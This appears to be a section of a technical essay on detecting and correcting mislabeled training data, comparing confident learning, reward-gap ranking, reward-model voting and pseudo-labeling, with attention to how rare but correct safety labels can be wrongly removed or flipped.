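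Cleanlab's *FAQ* acknowledges that the program lacks the data to diagnose label errors accurately in very small classes. It suggests merging these classes into a single "Other" class or removing them from the dataset first. Users can do this because the program can count the members of each class, but no count reveals a rare kind of case inside a large class. Cleanlab also warns users not to accept the predicted labels blindly, since many may be wrong, yet it calls automatic correction of training labels "fair game" because this should improve the model's performance. The corrections may improve average performance even if they damage rare cases.

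The mathematical case for confident learning rests on the strong assumption that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class. Leopards may be mislabeled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but every leopard must be equally likely to be mislabeled "jaguar". Northcutt and colleagues prove that under this assumption the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones, provided the model's probabilities are not too far off. In their example, a dog is labeled "fox", the threshold for "dog" is 0.8 and an ideal model would give "dog" a probability of 0.9. The method still catches the error if the actual model's probability is up to 0.1 too low. The proof does not cover a model that confidently misclassifies an unusual example.

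Northcutt and colleagues ran confident learning on Amazon reviews, using a simple classifier that averages the representations of the words. Most of the labels it ranked as most suspect were clear errors, such as one star on a glowing review. But it also misread a one-star review, "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", and suggested five stars. Northcutt and colleagues note that this kind of classifier handles sarcasm poorly. A better model would probably get this review right, but it would still misjudge other hard cases.

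### How often people upheld the flags

In their later study of test sets, *Pervasive Label Errors*, Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged label to five paid workers, who could choose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. A flag counted as upheld if fewer than three of the five chose the given label. The workers upheld an average of 51% of the flags across ten datasets, ranging from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for sound clips. The table also shows how often most workers agreed with the model's suggestion.

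| Dataset | Flags checked | Upheld | Majority chose the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% | 24% |
| Amazon reviews | 1,000 | 73% | 30% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 1,310 | 55% | 13% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 5,440 | 54% | 26% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 275 | 20% | 7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 15% | 10% |

The last column matters to a developer who wants to flip flagged labels. Of the 725 upheld flags on film reviews, 552 were on reviews where the workers reached no majority. Some of these may be contested cases, where a new label would be no better than the old one. If the developer had flipped all 1,310 flagged labels, a majority of workers would have supported only 173 of the changes.

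Experts then spent an average of 67 seconds on each ImageNet image they reviewed, compared with the workers' five. They judged 41% of the flagged labels wrong, close to the rate at which reviewers upheld Docta's changes to toxicity labels. They also found errors in 16% of a sample of unflagged images. Since the program had left 89% of the images unflagged, it probably missed about three errors for every one it found. As with Docta, the flags are most useful for deciding which labels people should review first, which is how Northcutt and colleagues recommend using them.

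Some of the wrongly flagged images were rare cases. One photograph, correctly labeled as an airplane, was taken from the pilot's seat and showed mostly runway and grass. Another showed only a small part of an old sewing machine.

### Artificial errors and human errors

Because reviewers usually see only flagged examples, checks like these show how many flags are wrong but not how many errors a program misses, as Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) point out in *AQuA*. Researchers therefore often add errors to a dataset on purpose and count how many a program finds. *AQuA* compared four detection methods on images, text, tables and time series. The neighbor comparison used in Docta came first and confident learning came last. Random errors were easier to find than errors whose probability depended on the example's content.

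Goswami and colleagues also trained classifiers on a dataset of hateful and ordinary tweets, without adding any label errors. The classifiers averaged an F1 of 73.6 with the original data and 65.1 after confident learning had removed the examples it flagged. But the programs were only lightly tuned, and confident learning did much better for Li and colleagues, who used strong pretrained image models. The quality of the model's predictions probably explains much of the difference.

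Li and colleagues compared confident learning with their own method, the label-swap audit, which examines a model that has already memorized its training labels. For each example, the audit calculates which parts of the network a further training step would change most. It flags the label if this pattern fits another class better than the given one. The table shows results for both methods on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The shares of errors found are calculated from the published flag rates and precision.

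| Labels | Labels that are wrong | Confident learning: errors found | Confident learning: flags that are right | Audit: errors found | Audit: flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 97% | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, human errors | 8% | 64% | 92% | 51% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100, random errors | 20% | 89% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100, human errors | 41% | 70% | 84% | 45% | 96% |

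Both methods miss many more human errors than random ones, because people make mistakes on confusing images. In another set of human labels for CIFAR-10, where 5% were wrong, confident learning found about two-thirds of the errors and the audit found 24%. In that set, 62% of the wrong labels were on images where fewer than 90% of annotators chose the true class, compared with 10% of the correct labels. This contradicts the assumption that every member of a class has the same chance of a wrong label. On CIFAR-100, the audit found 54% of the errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of those between closely related ones, such as two kinds of tree.

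False alarms depend more on the dataset. On the original CIFAR-100 labels, which the study treats as correct, confident learning flagged 4.6% of the images and the audit flagged 1.0%. On food photographs with labels taken from web pages, only 46% of confident learning's flags were right, compared with 80% on a similar collection with random errors. Artificial errors that imitate human confusion can also be difficult. When Li and colleagues moved 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels to a related class, 56% of confident learning's flags were right.

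Results were much worse on text, which makes up most alignment data. In a collection of news articles where 37% of the human labels were wrong, the audit flagged 0.6% to 8.1% of the labels, depending on the language model and the training run. With one model, RoBERTa, it found only about 2% of the errors. A low number of flags is therefore poor evidence that a text dataset is clean.

### The reward gap

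For preference pairs, this method usually relies on a reward model. The reward gap for each pair is *r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected), which also determines the training loss. A negative gap means the model scores the rejected response higher.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with the pairs in a different order. For every pair, they took the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score and averaged this gap across the ten models. The average gap was 9.16 for a pair in which a user asks for a singer's home address, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one supplies an address. It was 0.0027 for a pair in which a user wants help with a running routine and both responses ask what kind. For about a quarter of the pairs the average was below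 zero, even though the models had trained on those pairs.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs to check whether low gaps indicate wrong labels. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest gaps. New reward models they trained only on the fifth of the pairs with the lowest gaps did worse than chance, and flipping the labels in this fifth improved them. Models trained on the next fifth did about as well as chance, which suggests that those pairs were close calls.

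This is good evidence that most labels at the bottom of the ranking conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data, and many are surely wrong. But even by GPT-4's judgment, flipping the lowest 500 would have corrupted 82 correct labels. The true number could be higher, because GPT-4 and the reward models may get some of the same hard cases wrong. Averaging ten models reduces the effect of training order, but all ten were trained on the same data and can share its gaps and biases.

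Choosing how many labels to flag is another problem. If 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong and a developer flips the lowest 20%, at least half of the flips must be mistakes. Yeh and Li tested a version with eight reward models and chose the best-performing share between 10% and 40%. Removing the flagged pairs raised the trained model's average reward on three of four datasets, but flipping their labels lowered it on three.

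### Why correct labels can have a high loss

Confident learning and the reward gap both flag examples with a high loss, since the loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the label. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 household tips that a model cannot tell apart. Annotators correctly labeled 30 of them "unsafe" and mislabeled 10 harmless ones "unsafe". The model minimizes its total loss by giving every tip a 4% probability of being unsafe. All 40 "unsafe" labels then have a loss of 3.2, compared with 0.04 for the others. The loss can separate the 30 from the 10 only if the model learns what makes some tips dangerous, and it has few examples to learn from.

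Using held-out predictions makes correct labels on isolated cases more likely to be flagged. If a dataset contains only one answer about pool chlorine, the model that scores its label has trained on no others like it. Holding the answer out stops the model from memorizing the label if it is wrong, but also removes the only evidence for the label if it is correct.

Hard cases also get a high loss when many hurried annotators make the same mistake, because the model learns the mistake and assigns a low probability to the few correct labels. Those labels would also have low neighborhood agreement under Docta.

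False flags can concentrate strongly on examples that a model has not yet learned. Li and colleagues audited the original CIFAR-100 labels after only two passes through the training data. The audit flagged 65% of the images that the model still misclassified and 3.6% of those it classified correctly. After 40 passes, false flags fell to about 1% of all labels. But longer training also gives a model time to memorize wrong labels. Rare cases and errors can both have a high loss early in training and a low loss later, so some methods follow each example's loss throughout training.

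### Removing high-loss examples or giving them more weight

Other researchers treat a high loss as a reason to train more on an example. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu and colleagues (2021) do this to improve a model's performance on groups where it does badly, without needing to know which examples belong to which group. They train a first model and stop early, because with more training it could fit all the data and misclassify nothing. They then train a second model on the same data, but repeat each example that the first model misclassified several times. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) notes that developers have to tune when to stop training the first model.

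Confident learning could therefore remove a correct warning about pool chemicals, while *Just Train Twice* could repeat it five times. Developers who remove high-loss examples assume that most of them are mislabeled, or that the correct ones matter little to the final model. Those who repeat them assume that most of the labels are right and that the model has not learned a pattern it could learn with more training.

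Whether to remove or repeat high-loss examples depends on how many of them are errors. In the invented dataset of 10,000 labels with 500 errors and 200 rare cases, if exactly these 700 examples have a high loss, removing them loses two correct labels for every five errors. Repeating each one five times raises the rare cases from 2% to 7.8% of the training data, but it also raises the wrong labels from 5% to 19.5%. If careful annotators had left only 50 errors, removal would lose four correct labels for each error, while repetition would raise the rare cases to 9.1% and the wrong labels only from 0.5% to 2.3%. Removal looks reasonable for the first dataset if average performance is the goal, and repetition looks much better for the second.

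A developer cannot tell from the loss alone whether high-loss examples are mostly mislabeled or mostly correct. The workers in *Pervasive Label Errors* rejected 85% of the flags on handwritten digits and upheld 90% of those on sound clips, so a rule that suits one dataset can be badly wrong for another. Reviewing a few hundred high-loss examples by hand would give a reasonable estimate of how many are mislabeled. Even then, applying one rule to all of them will mishandle whichever kind is in the minority, and in safety data the rare correct warnings may be the most important examples to keep.

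## Relabeling by a vote of several models

Confident learning and the reward gap both rely on models trained on the dataset under review, so if a kind of case is rare in the dataset, the models were trained on few examples of it. Developers can avoid this problem by using existing models trained on other data. This is also cheap. Yeh and Li estimate that GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, can score the roughly 160,000 training pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data for about $350. Six public reward models can score them in under six hours on four graphics processors.

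### One judge, a majority or a unanimous vote

With a single judge, the developer gives a language model the prompt and both responses and asks it to rate each response from 1 to 10. The label is suspect if the rejected response gets the higher rating. Yeh and Li put the two responses in random order, because language models tend to favor a response based on its position.

The developer scores each pair with several reward models, and a model votes against the label if its reward gap is negative. Yeh and Li used a committee of six. Under the majority rule, a label is suspect when at least four models vote against it. Under the unanimous rule, all six must do so. Neither rule needs a quota, but both ignore the size of the gap, so a near tie counts as much as a clear preference.

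When the worried parent asks about a dangerous dose for a toddler, one response gives the dose at which to call a poison center, and the other is a refusal to discuss overdoses. An annotator correctly chooses the first. If several reward models have learned to favor refusals whenever a prompt mentions a dangerous dose, they will all vote against the annotator's label.

### The arithmetic of six votes

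The case for voting assumes that different models make different mistakes. Suppose each of six models errs on a pair with probability *e*, independently of the others. The probability that exactly *k* of them err is

P(*k*) = C(6, *k*) × *e*^*k* × (1 − *e*)^(6 − *k*),

where C(6, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* models out of six. Adding the results for four, five and six gives the chance that a majority votes against a correct label. A wrong label becomes suspect when enough models are right, so the same formula applies with *e* and 1 − *e* exchanged.

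| Each model's error rate | Correct labels flagged: majority | Correct labels flagged: unanimous | Wrong labels flagged: majority | Wrong labels flagged: unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% | 0.006% | 90% | 26% |
| 40% | 18% | 0.4% | 54% | 5% |
| 50% | 34% | 1.6% | 34% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 54% | 5% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 90% | 26% | 1.7% | 0.006% |

A single model that errs 20% of the time would flag 20% of the correct labels and catch 80% of the wrong ones. A majority of six such models would flag only 1.7% of the correct labels and catch 90% of the wrong ones. But if each model errs 80% of the time on a certain kind of case, the majority would flag 90% of the correct labels and catch almost none of the wrong ones. The label on the toddler question would then be more likely to be kept by one model than by six. A majority of 15 would do even worse, flagging 99.6% of the correct labels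 on such cases. Flagging a label only when all six models agree would keep about three-quarters of these correct labels, but it would also miss about three-quarters of the errors on ordinary pairs.

A low average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose each model errs on 80% of the hardest tenth of the pairs and on 13.3% of the rest. The average is again 20%, but the majority now votes against 9.4% of all correct labels instead of 1.7%, and 96% of these mistakes fall in the hardest tenth. The correlation between any two models' errors is just 0.25 in this example, and it arises only because the same pairs are difficult for all of them.

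### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On the HELM leaderboard, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched a third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

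These figures don't carry over directly to preference pairs. A pair has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong always agree, and the relevant measure is how often they get the same pairs wrong. Still, models that made unrelated mistakes would not give the same wrong answer so often, so the assumption of independent votes is hard to defend.

Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. This complicates choosing a committee, because the most accurate models are the obvious choices.

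Yeh and Li's committee has both features. They picked six of the highest-scoring public models on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Three are versions of Google's Gemma 2, and three come from Meta's Llama 3 family. All six scored between 90.5% and 93.8% on RewardBench's safety questions, but a model that gets 6% to 10% of all safety questions wrong could still get a much larger share of a rare kind wrong.

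More recent models also make many of the same mistakes as one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A majority vote of 15 independent voters, each right only 70% of the time, would be right 95% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but a developer with no answer key would not know which model to believe.

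Kim and colleagues showed that a model grading other models marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. A model judging labels will likewise tend to approve wrong ones that match its own errors. This is a particular risk when a similar model produced the labels.

### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Eight of them use four criteria for finding suspect pairs, each with one version that removes the pairs and one that flips them: GPT-4o as a single judge, the reward gap, the majority vote and the unanimous vote. The other five use simpler criteria. Two keep 6,000 prompts, selected for the number or variety of their topic tags, and three measure how much a prompt helps a language model predict the response.

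The four datasets are Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (169,352 pairs), PKU-SafeRLHF (81,105 pairs in the version Yeh and Li used), UltraFeedback (60,917 pairs labeled by GPT-4) and HelpSteer2 (9,125 pairs compared by people). For each method and dataset, they first trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model, to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it further with direct preference optimization.

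They compared the trained models by average reward and win-tie rate. The average reward is the mean score that a reward model outside the committee gives to a model's responses. The win-tie rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o rates the response of the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as that of a model trained on the uncleaned data. To save money, they calculated the win-tie rate from 200 randomly chosen test prompts. The table gives the average rewards for the judge and the votes.

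| Method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| One judge, removal | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| One judge, flipping | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Majority, removal | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority, flipping | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Unanimous, removal | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
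| Unanimous, flipping | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |

Majority-vote removal had the highest average reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. Yeh and Li then repeated the comparison with four other base models. On Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, the two datasets with safety comparisons, majority-vote removal raised the reward for all five models. On HelpSteer2, it lowered the reward for three of the five.

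The win-tie rates are less impressive. Majority-vote removal came first only on HelpSteer2. On PKU-SafeRLHF it reached 77%, but keeping the prompts with the most topic tags reached 78% without checking any labels. Some of the benefit of cleaning may therefore have little to do with wrong labels. With 200 prompts, chance can also move a rate by about six points in either direction. Because ties count in a model's favor, a rate above 50% doesn't show that the model won more often than it lost. Majority-vote flipping on PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, had a win-tie rate of 55% although it halved the average reward.

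The average reward has a different weakness, because reward models both vote on the data and score the results. If the committee and the scoring model share a bias, the committee will fit the data to that bias and the scoring model will score the result highly. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models, and majority-vote removal came first among the cleaning methods in seven of eight comparisons. The result therefore depends less on one scorer, but all three scorers are versions of Llama 3. People also compared responses to 50 prompts from Anthropic's data, and their judgments largely matched GPT-4o's. This human check is better evidence, though it covers only one dataset and one cleaning method.

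### Why flipping did worse than removal

The two majority-vote versions act on the same pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing these pairs raised the average reward from 6.318 to 8.478, and flipping them lowered it to 3.179. Removal also beat flipping on the other three datasets, and on all four when GPT-4o was the only judge.

Yeh and Li argue that flipping repairs only one kind of fault, an annotator choosing the wrong response. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The responses to such prompts are usually generic or invented, so swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels doesn't help. Other flagged pairs were labeled correctly, and flipping made their labels wrong.

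The order of training probably adds to the damage. The model first learns to imitate the chosen response, which after a mistaken flip is the worse one. The second stage then pushes it further in the same direction.

Flipping sometimes helped. On Anthropic's data, majority-vote flipping raised the average reward from 6.001 to 7.010. Under the unanimous rule, flipping beat removal on two of the four datasets. This fits the view that flipping is safer when a larger share of the flags are correct, since six votes against a label are stronger evidence than four.

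On PKU-SafeRLHF, unanimous-vote removal lowered the average reward to 3.273, about half the uncleaned score, while majority-vote removal gave the best score of any method. This is very strange, because unanimous-vote removal should be the more cautious method. It requires six votes against a pair's label rather than at least four, so it deletes only some of the pairs that majority-vote removal deletes. Yeh and Li do not explain the result.

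The other two scoring models also rated unanimous-vote removal well below no cleaning on PKU-SafeRLHF, so the low score is not specific to one scorer. A bad training run can't be ruled out, because the published scores include no range from repeated runs. But three separate methods scored between 3.18 and 3.27, which would be a surprising coincidence for three bad runs. Whatever the cause, it may also have affected majority-vote flipping, whose score is in the same range. The gap between 8.478 and 3.179 is therefore weaker evidence against flipping than the smaller but more consistent gaps elsewhere in the table.

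### Pairs with two harmful responses

Yeh and Li also looked at pairs in Anthropic's data where the single judge and the majority disagreed. The two responses were usually of similar quality, and in some pairs both were harmful. A single judge has to prefer one of two harmful responses, so it keeps about half of these pairs. According to Yeh and Li, six models give mixed votes and are more likely to remove the pair. They see this as an advantage because they consider such pairs low-quality and bad for training.

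Mixed votes alone cannot explain the higher removal rate. If each vote were a coin toss, at least four of six would go against the label only 34% of the time, and a three-three tie would leave the pair in the dataset. Independent models would each have to vote against the label about 58% of the time to remove more than half of the pairs. If Yeh and Li's observation is right, the models tend to favor the response that the annotators rejected. The annotators may have been careless with these pairs, or the models may share a different idea of which harmful response is worse.

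Some of these pairs are probably difficult safety choices that a model should learn. Suppose a user says they will take a drug at a party whatever anyone tells them. Both responses suggest a dose, but only one warns that mixing the drug with alcohol could stop the user's breathing. A strict policy would count both as harmful. An annotator who knows about the danger will still prefer the one with the warning, and the label records a difference that could matter a great deal to the user.

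The chosen response is nevertheless a poor example, and Yeh and Li's first stage of training teaches the model to imitate it, so removing the pair is reasonable in this case. A reward model could still learn from the comparison because it only learns to rank responses. A developer could therefore leave such pairs out of the imitation stage and keep them for training the reward model.

PKU-SafeRLHF records the severity of each harm and sorts harms into 19 categories, so a developer could fairly easily count the pairs that the vote removes at each severity level and in each category. Yeh and Li report scores only for whole datasets, not for rare kinds of case. They acknowledge that their design cannot measure how many correct labels a method flags or how many errors it misses, because nobody knows the true labels. They also warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

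### When experts checked the models' corrections

The best evidence for relabeling with models comes from a study in which experts checked the disputed labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 examples from each of four datasets that label whether a text is factually consistent with a source. They had four language models label every example under four prompts, then averaged the probabilities. Two members of the research team served as experts and judged the examples on which the average disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label.

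The models had found many real labeling errors. In one example, the source called Hillary Clinton the 2016 Democratic presidential nominee, but the original label marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it. The share of wrong labels ranged from 6% in a dataset of paraphrases to 21% in a dataset of dialogue. Paid online workers would have been a poor substitute for the models, because three workers labeling the same text agreed only slightly more often than chance.

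But the models were also wrong in many disagreements. The published percentages imply that they disagreed with about 182 of the 640 labels and that the experts agreed with the models on about 84 of those, or 46%. Flipping every disputed label would have made the dataset slightly less accurate. But when the models gave more than 95% probability to a different label, over two-thirds of the original labels were wrong. Nahum and colleagues also found that averaging more models and prompts made error detection more accurate.

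Nahum and colleagues then trained a smaller model on separate examples from the same datasets. When they acted only on labels that the language models contradicted with high confidence, flipping those labels worked better than removing the examples, the opposite of the usual result in PrefCleanBench. They suggest that flipping helped because it kept all the data and because these datasets contained so many errors. Each dataset had at most 840 training examples, so each removal took away a larger share of the data than it would in a dataset of 70,000 pairs.

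The type of label probably matters as well. A text is either consistent or inconsistent with its source, so flipping a wrong label always corrects it. But both responses in a preference pair may be bad, in which case neither order of "chosen" and "rejected" will make the pair a good example.

Even at high confidence, flipping makes some correct labels wrong. If two-thirds of 300 flagged labels are wrong, flipping all 300 reduces the number of wrong labels from 200 to 100. The models would have been confidently mistaken on all 100, so rare and hard cases could easily be overrepresented among them.

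The study's design also misses any mistakes that the models share with the annotators. When the models agreed with the annotators' label, Nahum and colleagues accepted it without expert review. Every correction therefore moved a label toward the models' answer. GPT-4, one of the four models, scored 0.81 on the original labels and 0.93 on the corrected ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of that rise probably comes from reviewing only the labels that the models disagreed with. The errors that the experts confirmed are still real, because the experts worked without seeing the models' answers.

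### Judgments on which models do little better than chance

Language models are well suited to checking a sentence against a source, because all the evidence is in the text. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them on the much harder task of judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated proposals written by a Claude model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

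Other researchers' ratings matched these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none did clearly better than guessing.

Some mistakes had common causes. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Running each comparison in both orders can reduce this problem. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, even when instructed not to. On 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, leaving the question out improved accuracy by 17 points. A vote cannot correct such a bias if most of the voters have it.

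Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of how well models carry out tasks on their own, but Baig and colleagues found that both performed near chance on this task. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little.

The researchers' choices are also an imperfect standard. Before their discussions, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so some of the pairs may be contested cases. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used little text for its reasoning and could not search the web. Both might do better with more time and resources. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when they let it reason at greater length, but four other models did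 not improve consistently.

An accuracy of 60% is too low for automatic relabeling, even when several models vote and make their mistakes independently. Suppose six such models, each as accurate as Fable 5, voted on 1,000 pairs of this kind, 100 of which had wrong labels. The majority would flag about 54 of the wrong labels and 161 of the correct ones. Flipping the flagged labels would raise the number of wrong labels from 100 to about 207.

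## How a model's mistakes return to it as training labels

A wrong label can outlast the round of cleaning that produced it. Developers train the next model on the cleaned data, and that model may check the same dataset again or label new examples. Researchers have studied this loop mostly in pseudo-labeling, which uses a model's predictions as training labels for unlabeled examples.

### Confirmation bias

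In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) tested pseudo-labeling on photographs. Their model first learned from a small set of human-labeled images. It then predicted the class of every other image and trained on both the human labels and these predictions, updating the predictions after each pass through the data.

Suppose the model gives a photograph of a dog a 60% probability of being a cat. If "cat" becomes the training label, the loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, and doesn't depend on the true class. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of "cat", so at the next update the model produces the same wrong label with more confidence. Arazo and colleagues call it confirmation bias when a model fits its own wrong labels, grows more confident in them and becomes harder to correct.

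They hid all but 500 or 4,000 of the labels in CIFAR-10 and tried two remedies. One is mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training the model on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, such as 70% cat and 30% truck. The other puts at least 16 human-labeled images in every training batch of 100. The table gives the share of validation images the model got wrong.

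| Method | 500 human labels | 4,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labeling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 human-labeled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Neither remedy adds any human labels. With 500 labels among 45,000 training images, pseudo-labels outnumber human labels by 89 to 1, and an ordinary batch contains about one human-labeled image. Requiring at least 16 human-labeled images per batch lowers the ratio to about five to one. Raising the minimum to 64 increased the error from 13.7% to 19.4%. Arazo and colleagues also found that the model's certainty in its wrong predictions rose sharply under plain pseudo-labeling, and that the remedies reduced it.

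These tests used classes of equal size, and the training included a penalty that pushed the model to predict every class equally often. That penalty suits CIFAR-10 but not a safety dataset with few unsafe texts. The tests are good evidence that wrong labels can reinforce themselves, but they do not show what happens to rare cases.

Later methods need fewer human labels, but their models still train on their own mistakes. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, tested one such method, FlexMatch, on artificial data with two classes. Its final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 human labels per class, but much less accurate with two. After the first 25 of 200 training steps, the method corrected few of its early mistakes. Adding better pseudo-labels from another source helped most at the start. If repeated cleaning behaves the same way,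 the first pass deserves the most careful review.

### Why some groups gain and others lose

*The Rich Get Richer*, which shares authors with the work on Docta, examines who benefits from pseudo-labels. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final model's error rate is no higher than

*η* + P(*Ỹ* ≠ *Ỹ**) + √(2 log(4/δ) / *N*).

Here *η* is the first model's error rate multiplied by the share of examples that have pseudo-labels. The middle term measures how uncertain the pseudo-labels are: *Ỹ* is a label drawn from the model's probabilities, and *Ỹ** is the most probable label. This term is zero if every pseudo-label is a single definite class. The last term shrinks as the number of examples, *N*, grows.

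Suppose two groups each have 100 human-labeled examples and 9,900 unlabeled ones, and δ is 5%. Using all 10,000 examples instead of 100 lowers the last term from 29.6 to 3.0 percentage points for both groups, a drop of 26.6. But if the first model is wrong on 10% of one group and 40% of the other, *η* adds 9.9 points for the first group and 39.6 for the second. The limit on the error therefore falls for the first group and rises for the second. The two effects cancel out when the first model's error rate is about 27%.

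This limit does not predict the actual error. The proof covers only one round of pseudo-labeling, which Zhu, Luo and Liu describe as a worst case because further rounds can improve the labels. Their main conclusion is that the first model's accuracy on a group is a major source of unequal results. Group size also matters, largely because a model tends to do badly on groups with few examples in its training data.

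To compare groups in practice, they define the benefit ratio:

The benefit ratio is the gain in accuracy from using pseudo-labels divided by the gain there would be if every label were correct, with both gains measured against the accuracy with human labels only.

Suppose pseudo-labels raise a group's accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a fully labeled dataset would raise it to 80%. The ratio of the gain from pseudo-labels to the gain from full labels is 15/20, or 75%. If another group's accuracy falls from 50% to 47% when full labels would raise it to 70%, its ratio is −3/20, or −15%.

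On CIFAR-10, classes with higher initial accuracy usually had higher benefit ratios. When five classes had 25 labels each and the other five had 12 each, pseudo-labeling lowered the already poor accuracy on dogs. In a test closer to the problem of rare cases, Zhu, Luo and Liu trained a classifier on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100 and measured its accuracy on the 100 narrower classes inside them. Some of the narrower classes had negative benefit ratios.

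They also tested toxic and non-toxic comments from the Jigsaw Toxicity dataset, grouped by the race each comment mentions. The table gives the number of comments in each group before balancing and the benefit ratios in percent.

| Comments | Number | Unbalanced, 400 labels | Labeled data balanced, 400 labels | All data balanced, 400 labels | All data balanced, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
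| Toxic, Asian | 466 | 24.71 | 28.18 | 28.57 | 13.04 |
| Toxic, Black | 1,673 | 21.76 | 20.00 | 0.00 | 25.00 |
| Toxic, Latin | 282 | 28.21 | 25.23 | 11.11 | 7.69 |
| Toxic, white | 3,254 | −9.57 | 33.93 | 40.63 | 24.00 |
| Non-toxic, Asian | 633 | 27.27 | 14.33 | 15.38 | 3.85 |
| Non-toxic, Black | 1,879 | −8.33 | −11.29 | 14.29 | 10.71 |
| Non-toxic, Latin | 511 | −13.82 | −10.37 | 6.90 | 16.67 |
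| Non-toxic, white | 2,652 | 29.47 | 3.70 | −7.41 | 20.00 |
| Standard deviation | | 19.28 | 17.29 | 15.29 | 7.64 |

In the unbalanced data, three groups lost accuracy: toxic comments mentioning white people, non-toxic comments mentioning Black people, and non-toxic comments mentioning Latin people. The last two losses mean more false alarms on harmless comments about Black and Latin people. The groups that lost accuracy were not all small. Toxic comments mentioning white people were the largest group, while the smallest, toxic comments mentioning Latin people, had one of the highest benefit ratios.

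Individual entries are weak evidence because Zhu, Luo and Liu tested on a tenth of the data, which would leave only about 28 toxic comments mentioning Latin people. The fall in the standard deviation from 19.28 to 7.64 is more informative, and most of it came from adding human labels. Their main table gives the final number of labels as 800, but their appendix reports a standard deviation of 11.69 for 800 labels and 7.64 for 1,200. Balancing the unlabeled comments is also hard in practice, because a developer would need to know which group each comment belongs to.

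Some groups' ratios ended lower than they started. Their accuracy did not necessarily fall, because the extra human labels also improved the starting point. With all data balanced, average accuracy across the groups rose from 67.9% with 400 labels to 73.5% with 1,200, and its standard deviation fell from 17.8 to 6.9 points.

### When cleaning becomes pseudo-labeling

Pseudo-labeling fills in missing labels, whereas a cleaning program can replace an annotator's label and so discard evidence. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time, and a model that has not seen their labels gives an 80% probability to the opposite label. If their mistakes are independent, the odds in favor of the annotator's label are 9/1 × 1/4, or 9 to 4, so it is right with a probability of 69%. A program that follows the model would still flip it. The model's probability should exceed 90% before it outweighs the annotator's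 label.

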